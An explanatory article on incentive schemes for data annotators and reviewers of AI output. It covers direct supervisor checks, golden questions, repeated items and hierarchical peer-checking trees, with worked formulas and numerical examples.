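# Peer checking of labelling and oversight work: incentives for truthful reports when workers differ in skill

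## Why labelling and checking work needs incentives

Peer checking is a way to control the quality of data labelling and of reviews of AI output. Workers check one another's answers, and a trusted evaluator directly checks only a small part of the work. The aim is to make careful work the most profitable choice for each worker when checking everything would be too expensive. Much of the theory comes from research on crowdsourcing, in which a company gives small tasks to a large group through an open call, and on peer grading, in which students mark each other's homework. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, which arises when one party pays for another's effort but cannot observe it.

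Here, a *worker* is a person or an AI model that labels items or checks outputs and responds to rewards and penalties. The *supervisor* is the trusted evaluator, whose time is scarce and whose answers are treated as correct or nearly correct. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, describe the typical crowd as people of unknown and very diverse abilities. An incentive scheme therefore has to handle both workers who are unwilling to take care and workers who take care but still make mistakes.

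### How the work is organised

Chatbot developers train their models partly on human choices. An annotator reads a conversation and two candidate replies and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that predicts such choices, and trains the chatbot to score well on it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia collected more than 40,000 such comparisons. Annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but could not use language models. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the more than 6,400 annotators, who came from 77 countries and regions.

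In the other common kind of job, an AI model proposes the label and a person approves or corrects it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) notes that major labelling platforms now support this arrangement. Meta used it to build the training data for *SAM 3* (2025), a model that finds every object in a picture matching a short phrase. One AI model suggested phrases and another drew a mask, the patch of pixels that an object covers. People accepted or rejected each mask, checked whether the model had missed any objects, and repaired the failures by hand. After they had worked through 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, Meta trained AI verifiers on their accept and reject decisions. The verifiers took over much of the checking and roughly doubled throughput, leaving the hard cases to people. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), a robot manipulation project, reviewers checked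 500 AI-drawn masks of single objects, spending 4.5 seconds on each. They accepted 76.6% unchanged, corrected 21.2% and rejected 2.2%.

The company that needs the labels rarely employs the people who make them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a statement from Anthropic that several outside platforms engage and manage its data workers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that supply specialists to the big AI laboratories. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, who grade AI output against detailed rubrics. The Dutch research centre SOMO counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling, and at least 30 intermediaries working for five large technology firms, according to Tech Policy Press.

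A project often has layers of reviewers too. *Cheems* (2025), an effort to build preference data in Chinese, documents them unusually well. Its 29 annotators each complete about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Two annotators judge each prompt without seeing each other's answers, and unresolved disagreements go up the hierarchy. One team then checks 30% of the results, another team independently checks 30%, and researchers validate the outcome. Reviewers at a later stage can overturn an earlier approval. The teams also slip items with settled answers into the review queue to check the reviewers. Even so, at least 40% of the annotations fall outside both 30% samples, because experienced reviewers are far scarcer than annotators.

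*Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic's early preference project of 2022 did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers still differ widely in how they validate annotations. Their methods include checking whether annotators agree and comparing annotations with the designers' own answers.

### Hidden effort

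A finished label reveals little about how carefully the annotator worked. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who decides how much of the time to choose as an attentive person would and how much to pick at random. The company sees only the labels. Suppose that 90% of attentive people would prefer reply A. Someone who pays attention half the time and flips a coin otherwise will pick A 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5). Telling that person from an attentive one takes a fair number of items. On items where attentive people split evenly, no number of labels is enough, because both annotators pick A half the time.

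Disagreement is ambiguous for the same reason. Nvidia kept the three closest ratings for each pair and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues read such a spread as a sign either that the question was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important, but the ratings alone do not show which. A company also cannot judge annotators by how well the finished chatbot performs, because developers mix annotations from many human and machine sources before training, as Liu and colleagues note.

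A supervisor could check the work by redoing it, but a proper check of a comparison between two long replies takes about as long as the original judgement, because the checker has to read the same text and verify the same claims. At an assumed ten minutes each, one person would need about 6,700 hours to check Nvidia's dataset, which is more than three years of full-time work. A company with that much trusted labour available would have little need for annotators. Some projects still review everything. *StarFlow* (2025), which turns sketches into workflows, had a specialist and then a second reviewer check every annotation. More often, projects check a sample. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a robotics project, sends its human inspectors mainly to items that automatic checks have flagged or on which the AI annotator reported low confidence.

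Without checks, payment per item rewards guessing. If a platform pays one dollar per comparison, an annotator who spends six minutes on each earns $10 an hour, while one who guesses after 30 seconds earns $120. The guesser is still right about half the time when choosing between two replies. Careless work looks even more accurate when the task is to approve AI suggestions. In the *Affordance2Action* audit, a reviewer who accepted every single-object mask would have matched the careful reviewers on more than three-quarters of them.

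Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but workers earn the same whether or not they work carefully. Mercor pays its specialists this way, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Deadlines can also make workers rush. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a Guardian report about a rater of Google's Gemini models whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more.

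None of this shows that most annotators cheat. Agreement in Nvidia's dataset was high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), although Wang and colleagues attribute part of that to removing outlying ratings and under-performing annotators. But a buyer who relies on annotators' goodwill has no good way to tell when they lack it.

### The basic model

To study the problem, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, strip it down to a few quantities:

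- *k* is the number of tasks each worker receives.
- *e* is the probability that the worker's answer to a task is wrong. The worker chooses it by choosing how much care to take.
- *f(e)*, the effort function, is what it costs the worker, per task, to keep the error probability at or below *e*. It covers time and tedium, in the same units as money.
- *ε*, the error target, is the highest error probability that the scheme should allow. A worker whose *e* lies below *ε* is *on target*.
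- *C*, the penalty, is what the worker loses when a checked answer disagrees with the checker's. A matching answer costs nothing.

The supervisor at the top can find the right answer to any task but has time for only a few. The worker minimises a total loss, which is the effort *k·f(e)* plus *C* times the number of mistakes the worker expects a checker to find. A fixed wage does not depend on *e*, so it does not affect the worker's choice. If nobody checks anything, the second term is zero and the worker minimises the loss by making no effort, which on a two-way question means guessing, with *e* = 1/2.

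Suppose that achieving an error probability of *e* costs *f(e)* = (1 − 2*e*)²/*e* cents per task. Guessing (*e* = 50%) costs nothing. An error probability of 20% costs 1.8 cents, 10% costs 6.4 cents, 5% costs 16.2 cents and 2.5% costs 36.1 cents. Each halving of the error adds more than twice as much cost as the previous halving.

The model requires *f* to be decreasing and convex, which means that it falls as *e* grows and that its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. The first requirement holds almost by definition. A worker who has put in enough effort to keep the error probability at or below 5% has also met a bound of 10%, so the looser bound cannot require more effort.

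The cost curve is convex because the worker can mix error levels across tasks. Suppose that, per task, 10% error costs 6 cents, 20% costs 5 cents and 30% costs 1 cent. A worker could do half the tasks at 10% error and half at 30%, averaging 20% error at 3.5 cents per task. An average error of 20% therefore costs at most 3.5 cents, which removes the bulge in the curve. The curve could still have straight stretches, but De Alfaro and colleagues assume it has none, which gives the worker a single best choice of *e*. The argument also assumes that the worker cannot tell which tasks a checker will look at, since only then does the average error alone matter.

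The model requires answers that a checker can confirm or refute. Checkers can come reasonably close to this when judging whether a mask covers the right object, but not when judging which of two short stories is better. Liu and colleagues stress that most language tasks have no clearly correct label. On such tasks, "wrong" can only mean "different from what the supervisor would say", so *e* combines carelessness with differences of taste. For numerical grades, de Alfaro and colleagues have a parallel version in which the variance of the grade replaces *e* and the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the worker's grade and the checker's.

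### Two meanings of "truthful"

De Alfaro and colleagues call a worker truthful when *e* is below *ε*. Elsewhere in the incentives literature, the word usually means that someone reports what they believe. These are different properties, so *on target* here refers to the first and *honest report* to the second.

A conscientious annotator with school-level chemistry might read two replies about drug interactions and honestly report which one she believes is correct, yet be wrong 30% of the time when the target error rate is 10%.

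Suppose a worker has 100 tasks, including 10 golden questions, which are tasks with known answers that the company uses to measure his accuracy. De Alfaro and colleagues warn that workers can sometimes identify these by comparing notes, because a task on everyone's list is probably a test, and students remember an odd piece of homework. Suppose he identifies all ten, works carefully on them with an error probability of 2%, and guesses on the other 90. The company measures an error rate of 2%, but his true rate across the batch is about 45%. He is neither honest nor on target on the ordinary tasks, and the model's single *e* does not describe him, because he works differently on the tasks he knows are checks.

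A penalty can change the guesser's behaviour once he can no longer spot the tests, because he is choosing to guess. It does much less for the chemistry annotator. She can avoid some errors by working harder, but if removing the rest takes more effort than avoiding the penalty is worth to her, she will rationally keep her error rate above 10% and go on reporting honestly.

### What the other workers do

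When colleagues do the checking, a worker's best choice can depend on how careful those colleagues are. Game theory has a weaker and a stronger standard for judging such situations.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each worker, in which no worker would gain by changing only their own choice. If a platform pays workers only for matching one another, then everyone clicking "first reply" on every item is a Nash equilibrium, because a worker who starts reading the replies spends effort and loses matches.

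A *dominant strategy* is a worker's best choice whatever the other workers do. If the supervisor personally checks one random label from each annotator and deducts *C* for a mistake, an annotator's loss doesn't depend on what colleagues do, so the level of care that minimises that loss is a dominant strategy.

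## Direct checks by a trusted supervisor

A supervisor can discourage carelessness most directly by redoing some of the work and fining workers for mistakes. De Alfaro and colleagues calculate how much checking this takes. In their one-level scheme, the supervisor picks some workers at random, redoes one task from each, and deducts the penalty *C* if the worker got it wrong. Workers know how likely a check is, but not which task the supervisor will choose.

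### How often the supervisor has to check

Let *p* be the probability that the supervisor checks a given worker. A worker with *k* tasks and error probability *e* expects to lose

*L(e)* = *k·f(e)* + *e·p·C*.

The second term is the expected fine. Taking more care raises the effort and lowers the fine. The worker's loss is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative of *L* equals zero:

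−*f′(e)* = *p·C/k*.

The quantity −*f′(e)* is the rate at which effort per task rises as the worker pushes the error probability down. Since *f* is strictly convex, this rate climbs as *e* falls. If *p·C/k* is larger than −*f′(ε)*, the balance point must therefore lie at an error probability below *ε*. Rearranging gives the condition for workers to be on target:

*p* > −*f′(ε)·k/C*.

Suppose that effort costs *f(e)* = −ln *e* dollars per task, so that −*f′(e)* = 1/*e*. Keeping the error probability at 10% then costs $2.30 per task, and keeping it at 1% costs $4.61. With five tasks per worker and a target of 10%, the condition becomes *p* > 50/*C*. The supervisor then has to check each worker with a probability above 0.8 if the penalty is $62.50, or above 0.1 if it is $500. For 10,000 workers, that means more than 8,000 checks at the smaller penalty and more than 1,000 at the larger one.

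At an error probability of 10%, lowering it by one more percentage point costs a worker about 10 cents per task, or 50 cents over the batch. When *p·C* is $50, this also saves the worker 50 cents in expected fines, so the worker stops at 10%. If the supervisor kept the $62.50 penalty but checked only 40% of workers, the worker's best choice would be an error probability of 20%.

### Why the load grows, and what larger penalties buy

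The condition does not depend on the number of workers, because each worker responds only to their own chance of being checked. A platform that doubles its workforce therefore has to double its checks. Giving each worker more tasks does not help, because a single check has to deter carelessness on more of them. A worker with ten tasks needs twice the checking probability of a worker with five. (If the formula gives a probability above one, the supervisor has to check more than one of that worker's tasks or raise the penalty.) However many workers there are, the supervisor must check at least a fraction −*f′(ε)/C* of all answers. This is 16% in the example with the $62.50 penalty and 2% with the $500 penalty.

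De Alfaro and colleagues derive this formula for a supervisor who never makes mistakes, the best case for direct checking. It also holds in their version for numerical grades. They propose the supervision tree, in which workers check one another in layers, because of this growth in checks.

A larger penalty allows less frequent checks but exposes workers to a riskier gamble. Only the product *p·C* matters to a worker who cares about average losses, and at the threshold a worker with 10% error expects to lose $5 under either penalty. However, about eight such workers in 100 lose $62.50 with the smaller penalty, while about one in 100 loses $500 with the larger one, over a batch that took $11.50 worth of effort. Many people would want higher pay before accepting the larger penalty, and a platform would struggle to collect it.

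The platform could instead offer the $500 as a bonus and withhold it from anyone the supervisor catches in a mistake. The incentive is the same, but 99 workers in 100 collect the bonus, so the platform pays about $4.95 million for 10,000 workers. With a $62.50 bonus and eight times as much checking, it would pay $575,000 in bonuses. The larger bonus saves 7,000 checks at about $625 each, so checking more often is cheaper unless a check uses more than $625 of the supervisor's time.

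### One check for several workers

Platforms often give the same task to several people and combine their answers. In that case, the supervisor can work out the right answer once and use it to grade everyone who did the task.

Checking one task grades every worker who did it, so de Alfaro and colleagues set aside some tasks, called *peg tasks*, for the supervisor to check. Suppose each worker does *k* tasks and each task goes to *k* workers. The platform divides the workforce into groups of *k*, gives each group one peg task in common, and assigns the remaining tasks in any way that keeps to those numbers. The supervisor can then grade every worker by checking every peg task. With 10,000 workers and *k* = 5, there are 2,000 peg tasks. To check each worker with probability 0.8, the supervisor checks 1,600 of them, and for a probability of 0.1, 200. Both are a fifth of the earlier figures.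 No other arrangement with five workers per task can cover everyone with fewer checks, since each check grades only five people.

Peg tasks let a platform collect extra answers per task without extra supervision, but they do not reduce the supervision needed per labelled item. Ten thousand workers doing five tasks each produce 50,000 answers, which cover only 10,000 tasks at five answers per task. If the platform wanted just one answer per task, 2,000 workers could label the same 10,000 tasks, and the supervisor would again need 1,600 checks for a probability of 0.8. If the number of answers per task stays the same, the number of checks still grows in proportion to the workforce.

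A supervisor could grade all workers with a single check by giving them all one task. But that would waste thousands of answers, and workers who talked to each other would soon notice that they had the same task. Even for ordinary peg tasks, de Alfaro and colleagues assume that workers cannot compare their work.

Sometimes the supervisor arrives after the platform has handed out the tasks and can use only the overlaps that already exist. Finding the smallest set of tasks that includes at least one from every worker is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. De Alfaro and colleagues prove this by showing that vertex cover, a well-known NP-hard problem, is a special case in which every worker does exactly two tasks. If each task is a junction and each worker is a road between two junctions, the supervisor needs the fewest junctions that touch every road.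 Fast approximate methods need at most *k* times as many checks as the smallest possible set.

### Golden questions

Golden questions let the platform reuse the supervisor's answers even more. Once the supervisor has answered ten of them, the platform can use those ten to test 10,000 workers, and hiring another 10,000 creates no extra work for the supervisor.

Test questions also take up workers' paid time without producing new data, and someone has to prepare them. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that a teacher would need a new set for each homework assignment and could not prepare it before the students hand in their work. They also describe a method by Oleson and colleagues that partly automates the preparation. It takes tasks on which several reliable workers agreed and inserts typical errors to make new test items, but a person still has to identify which errors are typical.

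The more serious problem is that workers can identify the golden questions by comparing notes. Suppose each of 10,000 workers gets the same ten golden questions, along with 90 ordinary tasks drawn at random from a pool of 50,000. Any two workers' lists will have the ten golden questions in common and usually nothing else.

A larger stock of golden questions makes it harder for workers to find the tests by comparing lists. If the supervisor prepares 1,000 and each worker gets ten at random, two lists will rarely share any. But each golden question still appears on about 100 lists, while an ordinary task appears on about 18, so workers who pool hundreds of lists on a forum could pick out the tests. To hide the tests completely, the platform would have to use each golden question no more often than an ordinary task, which would take about 5,600 golden questions. These would then be peg tasks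 with answers prepared in advance, and the supervisor's load would again grow with the workforce. The supervisor can prepare fewer only because workers do not compare their lists very thoroughly.

Yin and colleagues study workers who correct an AI assistant's labels. In this setting, a golden question reveals inattention only if the assistant's suggestion is wrong. A golden question with a wrong suggestion is called a sentinel task.

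### Paying a bonus for passing a test

Liu and colleagues examine how well a company can do with a bonus based on golden questions. They use a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of moral hazard, with the company as the principal and the annotator as the agent. The company first offers a base payment, a bonus and a pass mark. The annotator takes the job only if it beats their next-best option, and then chooses a level of care, *θ*. The company estimates *θ* by finding the value that makes the annotator's answers to *n* golden questions most probable, and it pays the bonus if the estimate clears the pass mark.

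The benchmark is an ideal company that can see *θ* directly and pays for the care it wants. A real company does worse because a careful annotator can fail the test through bad luck. Liu and colleagues assume annotators are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average payment in return for certainty, so the company has to pay them extra to make up for the risk. If annotators cared only about average pay, one golden question would be enough, for the same reason that a rare check with a huge penalty works in the model of de Alfaro and colleagues.

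Liu and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen bonus and pass mark, the company's shortfall against the ideal shrinks at the rate Θ(1/√(*n* log *n*)). The symbol Θ means that the shortfall falls at this rate, up to a constant factor. No pass-or-fail bonus can improve on the rate in general. Raising *n* from 100 golden questions to 400 would reduce the shortfall to about 44% of its original size.

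That is surprisingly slow compared with ordinary quality control, where the chance of wrongly failing a good batch falls exponentially as the inspector tests more items. Unlike a batch of goods, annotators react to being inspected. As the test grows more precise, someone working well above the pass mark becomes almost certain to get the bonus, so they can take less care and still expect to pass. They keep easing off until the risk of failing is large enough to matter again.

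An example with normally distributed scores shows the effect. Suppose that each golden answer gets a quality score averaging *θ*, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the bonus is just enough to compensate the annotator for the effort of raising *θ* by one point. Suppose also that the pass mark is low enough to be worth meeting. With 25 golden questions, the annotator aims 0.235 points above the pass mark and fails 12% of the time. With 400, the annotator aims 0.10 points above it and fails 2.1% of the time. If the annotator had kept the original margin, the chance of failing would have dropped to about one in a million. The company can raise the pass mark to restore the level of care, but the annotator will settle just above the new mark and still fail about as often.

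Paying annotators in proportion to their average result on the golden questions avoids the sharp cut-off. The shortfall then shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of golden questions. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because the pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much care the annotator takes.

### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for a golden question from the model. Attentive people should agree on its answer, since otherwise a wrong answer may reflect only a difference in taste. The question should also have the same format and source as the ordinary items, so that annotators cannot recognise it.

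To find such questions among preference data, they use a reward model to select the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from an even split. For the tenth of pairs where the model was most certain, its prediction matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six public datasets they tried. They suggest that experts choose the final questions from the model's shortlist. They also suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because workers can more easily defeat a small set.

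The two criteria can conflict. The pairs on which a reward model is most certain tend to be easy, and an annotator may notice that a few items are much more obvious than the rest. Easy pairs can catch someone who is not reading, but they cannot show whether an attentive annotator can handle difficult ones.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each annotator saw nine pairs of replies to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer reply in each. Two of the nine were golden questions. All annotators knew they would earn a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they answered the attention checks correctly. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line that identified each as an attention check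 and gave the reply to select.

The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven ordinary questions, which also had fairly clear answers:

| Type of golden question | Annotators who passed | Annotators who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised as an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly labelled as a check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. One wrong answer out of seven lowers an annotator's accuracy by 14 points, so even the larger gap amounts to less than one question per person, and a difference of four points between two groups of 45 could easily be chance. Because everyone was eligible for the bonus, the experiment tests how well golden questions identify careful annotators, but not whether paying for correct answers makes people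 more careful.

### Checking annotators against themselves

Golden questions work only where the company can find items with clear answers. For matters of taste, the usual fallback is to have an expert relabel some items and see how often the annotator agrees. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many items a company must check this way to tell an annotator who always pays attention from one who does so only, say, 80% of the time. On three of four preference datasets, it needs roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator, even under the optimistic assumption that the expert knows exactly what share of people would prefer each reply. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that could mean a few hundred expert checks weekly. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs have a clear winner, far fewer are enough.

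Their alternative is to show the annotator some items twice and count how often the two answers match. Let *η* be the share of items on which the annotator pays attention. An inattentive annotator flips a coin, so the answers match half the time. An attentive one gives different answers with probability *δ*/2, where *δ* measures how unstable the person's own judgement is. The overall probability of a match is

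1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2.

With an expert, the probability of agreement is 1/2 + *η·c*/2, where *c* measures how closely the expert's preferences match those of attentive annotators. Comparing the two formulas gives the main result, which is that repeating items reveals more about attention than asking an expert whenever 1 − *δ* is greater than *c*. This is likely when tastes differ between people but each person's taste is stable.

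Suppose that on every item 75% of attentive people prefer the same reply, and that the expert also picks that reply 75% of the time. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who is attentive 80% of the time agrees 60% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other takes about 4,100 expert checks. If attentive people make the same choice 95% of the time when shown an item again, the two annotators match their own earlier choices 95% and 86% of the time. About 110 repeated items are then enough to tell them apart, using annotators' time instead of the expert's.

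A more informative check also makes a bonus depend less on luck, so the company comes closer to the ideal with the same number of checked items. Liu and colleagues prove that when pay is proportional to the match rate, the gap to the ideal shrinks at a rate of 1/*n*, the best any payment scheme can achieve.

How well this works depends on how consistent attentive people are. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues set *δ* to 0.02, meaning attentive annotators repeat 99% of their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot replies that draw on their personal details, found much less consistency. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer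 that the replies were about the same, so some of the mismatches may be switches to a tie. If attentive annotators matched themselves only 68% of the time, the company in the example would need about 1,900 repeated items instead of 110. That is still fewer than the 4,100 expert checks, but too many to be practical.

A shorter delay would raise the match rate, partly because annotators would remember their earlier choices. Lazy annotators can also be consistent. Someone who always picks the longer reply will match their own earlier answers perfectly, even though inattentive annotators choose at random in the model. Swapping the order of the two replies would expose someone who always clicks the first one, but not someone who always picks the longer one.

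Consistency can also mislead in the other direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that people often answer survey questions without having a settled opinion, so an honest and attentive annotator may give different answers on different days. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the company means something else will still look reliable. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A company that pays for consistency may therefore change how its data represent people's values, even if every annotator it drops was attentive.

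## Workers checking workers in a supervision tree

In the supervision tree of de Alfaro and colleagues, the supervisor checks a few workers, each of them checks a few more, and so on until the tree covers everyone. Workers therefore do almost all of the checking, and they too dislike effort and make mistakes. For the tree to work, a worker six levels below the supervisor must have much the same reason to be careful as one directly below.

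### Building the tree

The platform builds the tree from the bottom up. Suppose there are eight tasks and each worker does two.

1. At the bottom, Ana gets tasks 1 and 2, Ben gets 3 and 4, Carla gets 5 and 6, and Dev gets 7 and 8.
2. For the next level, the platform picks one task at random from each of these lists. Eva gets task 2 from Ana's list and task 3 from Ben's. Farid gets task 5 from Carla's and task 8 from Dev's.
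3. The supervisor gets one random task from Eva's list, say task 3, and one from Farid's, say task 8.

The platform then deducts the penalty *C* from Ana's pay if her answer to task 2 differs from Eva's, and from Eva's pay if her answer to task 3 differs from the supervisor's. Eva's pay does not depend on Ana's answers.

If the number of tasks doubles, the platform adds a level and the supervisor still answers only two tasks. With 10,000 workers and *k* = 5 tasks each, the levels hold 8,000, 1,600, 320, 64, 13 and 3 workers from bottom to top, and the supervisor answers three tasks. Direct checks with a $62.50 penalty required the supervisor to answer more than 8,000.

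The tree does not reduce the total amount of checking. Someone checks one of each worker's five answers, and the 2,000 workers above the bottom level spend all their time on tasks that other workers also do. The platform pays for 50,000 answers and gets labels for 40,000 tasks.

The overhead is smaller if the platform wants several answers per task anyway and uses peg tasks. De Alfaro and colleagues call this arrangement a supervision hierarchy. If 10,000 workers do five tasks each, with five answers per task, they share 2,000 peg tasks. A tree of 400, 80, 16 and 4 additional workers can check all of these tasks, and the supervisor checks one answer from each of the top four workers.

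Everyone in the tree does the same kind of work. Eva answers task 3 herself, and the platform compares her answer with Ben's. If she only had to approve or reject his answer, she could do so without reading the task.

Workers also don't know which of their tasks they share with the person above them. If Eva knew that the supervisor would see only task 3, she could do that one carefully and guess on task 2, and the platform would then judge Ana against Eva's guess.

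### When the checker makes mistakes too

A worker in the tree can lose the penalty despite being right, because the person above may be wrong. Let *e* be the worker's error probability and *w* the superior's. De Alfaro and colleagues write the worker's expected loss as

*L* = *k·f(e)* + *e*(1 − *w*)*C* + (1 − *e*)*w·C* + *e·w·D*.

The first term is effort. The next two are the expected penalties when only the worker is wrong and when only the superior is wrong. The last term covers the case where both are wrong. On a question with two possible answers, they must have given the same wrong answer, so *D* is zero. With more possible answers, they may give different wrong answers, and *D* lies between zero and *C*.

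On questions with two possible answers, each extra percentage point of error raises the worker's expected penalty by (1 − 2*w*) × *C*/100, where *w* is the superior's error rate and *C* is the penalty for disagreeing with the superior. The increase is 1% of *C* if the superior is always right and 0.8% of *C* if the superior is wrong 10% of the time. It falls to zero if the superior guesses, because a guess matches the worker's answer half the time whether or not the worker took care.

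A worker who is certain to be checked by a colleague with a 10% error rate therefore has the same incentives as one who has an 80% chance of being checked by a perfect supervisor.

Judging workers by whether they agree with a superior can be unfair to them. When a worker and a superior both have 10% error, they disagree 18% of the time, and in half of those cases the worker was right. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015), which describes an earlier version of the scheme for classrooms, also concedes that it is not individually fair, since a student's reward depends on the behaviour of everyone above them in the tree.

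### Why the incentive reaches the bottom

The main theorem for workers with identical effort functions concerns an error target *ε* below 1/2. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that every worker is on target in every Nash equilibrium if

*C* ≥ −*f′(ε)·k*/(1 − 2*ε*).

The proof works down from the top. The supervisor need not be perfect, but must have an error probability below *ε*. A worker directly below the supervisor minimises *L* by choosing the *e* at which

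−*k·f′(e)* = (1 − 2*w*)*C* + *w·D*.

As with direct checks, the left side is the cost of further care, the right side is the penalties it saves, and the two are equal at the worker's chosen *e*. Since *w* is below *ε* and *D* is not negative, the right side is larger than (1 − 2*ε*)*C*, which is at least −*k·f′(ε)* by the condition on the penalty. Further care therefore costs more at *e* than at *ε*, so *e* is below *ε*.

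The argument required only that the supervisor's error probability be below *ε*. The workers at level 1, directly below the supervisor, now meet this condition too, so the same argument applies to the workers below them at level 2, and so on to the bottom of the tree.

In the example used for direct checks (*f(e)* = −ln *e* dollars per task, *k* = 5 and a 10% target), the required penalty is 50/0.8 = $62.50. If a perfect checker looked at one answer from each worker, the penalty would need to be just over $50. The extra $12.50 makes up for the checkers' mistakes, and it does not increase with the depth of the tree.

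This result is stronger than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Workers at level 1 have a dominant strategy, because the supervisor's answer is the only other answer that affects their loss. Once workers at level 2 recognise this, they also have a single best choice, and so on down the tree. Workers have to reason about the people above them, but they never have to guess which of several equilibria their colleagues will settle on.

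Workers lose this certainty if they check each other in both directions. *Managing Information Production in Teams* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2024) models an employer who assigns workers to related questions arranged along a line and knows the answer at one end. The cheapest way to make honest work the only reasonable outcome is to pay each worker for matching the neighbour on the side of the known answer. Rewarding some workers for matching both neighbours makes better use of the reports and costs less if everyone works. But it also creates an equilibrium in which everyone shirks, because each worker's effort is worthwhile only if others work too.

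### Error rates level by level

A worker's error rate depends on the superior's, so it changes from level to level. For two-way questions, a perfect supervisor and *f(e)* = −ln *e*, de Alfaro and colleagues derive the rate at level *t* from the rate one level up:

*e*ₜ = (*k/C*)/(1 − 2*e*ₜ₋₁), with *e*₀ = 0.

The following illustrations come from putting *k* = 5 and three different penalties into this formula:

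| Level below the supervisor | *C* = $62.50 | *C* = $50 | *C* = $39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| 4 | just under 10% | 13.6% | 21.1% |
| 5 | just under 10% | 13.8% | 22.2% |
| 6 | just under 10% | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| Resting point | 10% | 13.8% | none |

With the $62.50 penalty, the error rate rises towards 10% but never reaches it, and most of the rise happens in the first two steps. Near 10%, an extra percentage point of error at one level raises the error rate at the next by only about a quarter of a point, so the effect of a less careful superior shrinks quickly from level to level.

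With a $50 penalty, the supervisor's direct subordinates meet the 10% error target exactly. Everyone below them exceeds it, but error rates level off at 13.8%.

The error rate settles only if the penalty *C* is at least 8*k*, or $40 in this example, because a steady rate must satisfy *e*(1 − 2*e*) = *k/C* and the left side is never larger than 1/8. With a $39 penalty, the error rate climbs slowly at first, reaches 25% around level 9 and then climbs faster. From level 18 onwards, everyone guesses.

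A tree with five tasks per worker would need trillions of workers to reach level 18. Two tasks per worker and a penalty of $15.60 would give the same error rates with about 260,000 workers. In a six-level tree for 10,000 workers, the $39 penalty leads to a 23% error rate at the bottom, more than twice the target.

De Alfaro and colleagues also show that no penalty below this bound works for every tree and every effort function. Their proof uses the same effort function with a target below 25%. They assume that the penalty is slightly below the bound and that every worker still meets the target. Each level's error rate must then exceed the previous level's by at least some fixed amount, so in a deep enough tree the rate passes *ε*, which contradicts the assumption. In the example, lowering the penalty from $62.50 to $62 raises the error rate at level 4 to 10.1%, just over the target.

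A particular tree may need a smaller penalty. Any penalty above $50 is enough with one level, and any penalty above $60 is enough with two. Questions with many possible answers also lower the required penalty. If two wrong answers never match, *D* equals *C* and the required penalty falls to about $55.60 at any depth.

### Why workers must know their level

The proof starts with workers who know that the supervisor will check them. If the platform doesn't tell workers their level, no worker knows this, so the proof doesn't apply.

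Suppose all 10,000 workers answer "A" to everything, and one of them considers answering carefully instead. The supervisor checks at most five people, so this worker has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being checked by the supervisor. Continuing to answer "A" therefore costs at most about 3 cents in expected penalties. If "A" is right only half the time, careful answers would match the superior's "A" only half the time, and the worker would lose about $31 on average, on top of the effort. Everyone answering "A" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it leaves workers better off than careful work. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are more than 2*k* workers.

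Telling workers their level removes this equilibrium. Workers at level 1 know that the supervisor will compare one of their answers with the truth, so they work carefully. Workers at level 2 then lose by answering "A", so they work carefully too, and the same reasoning applies to each level below.

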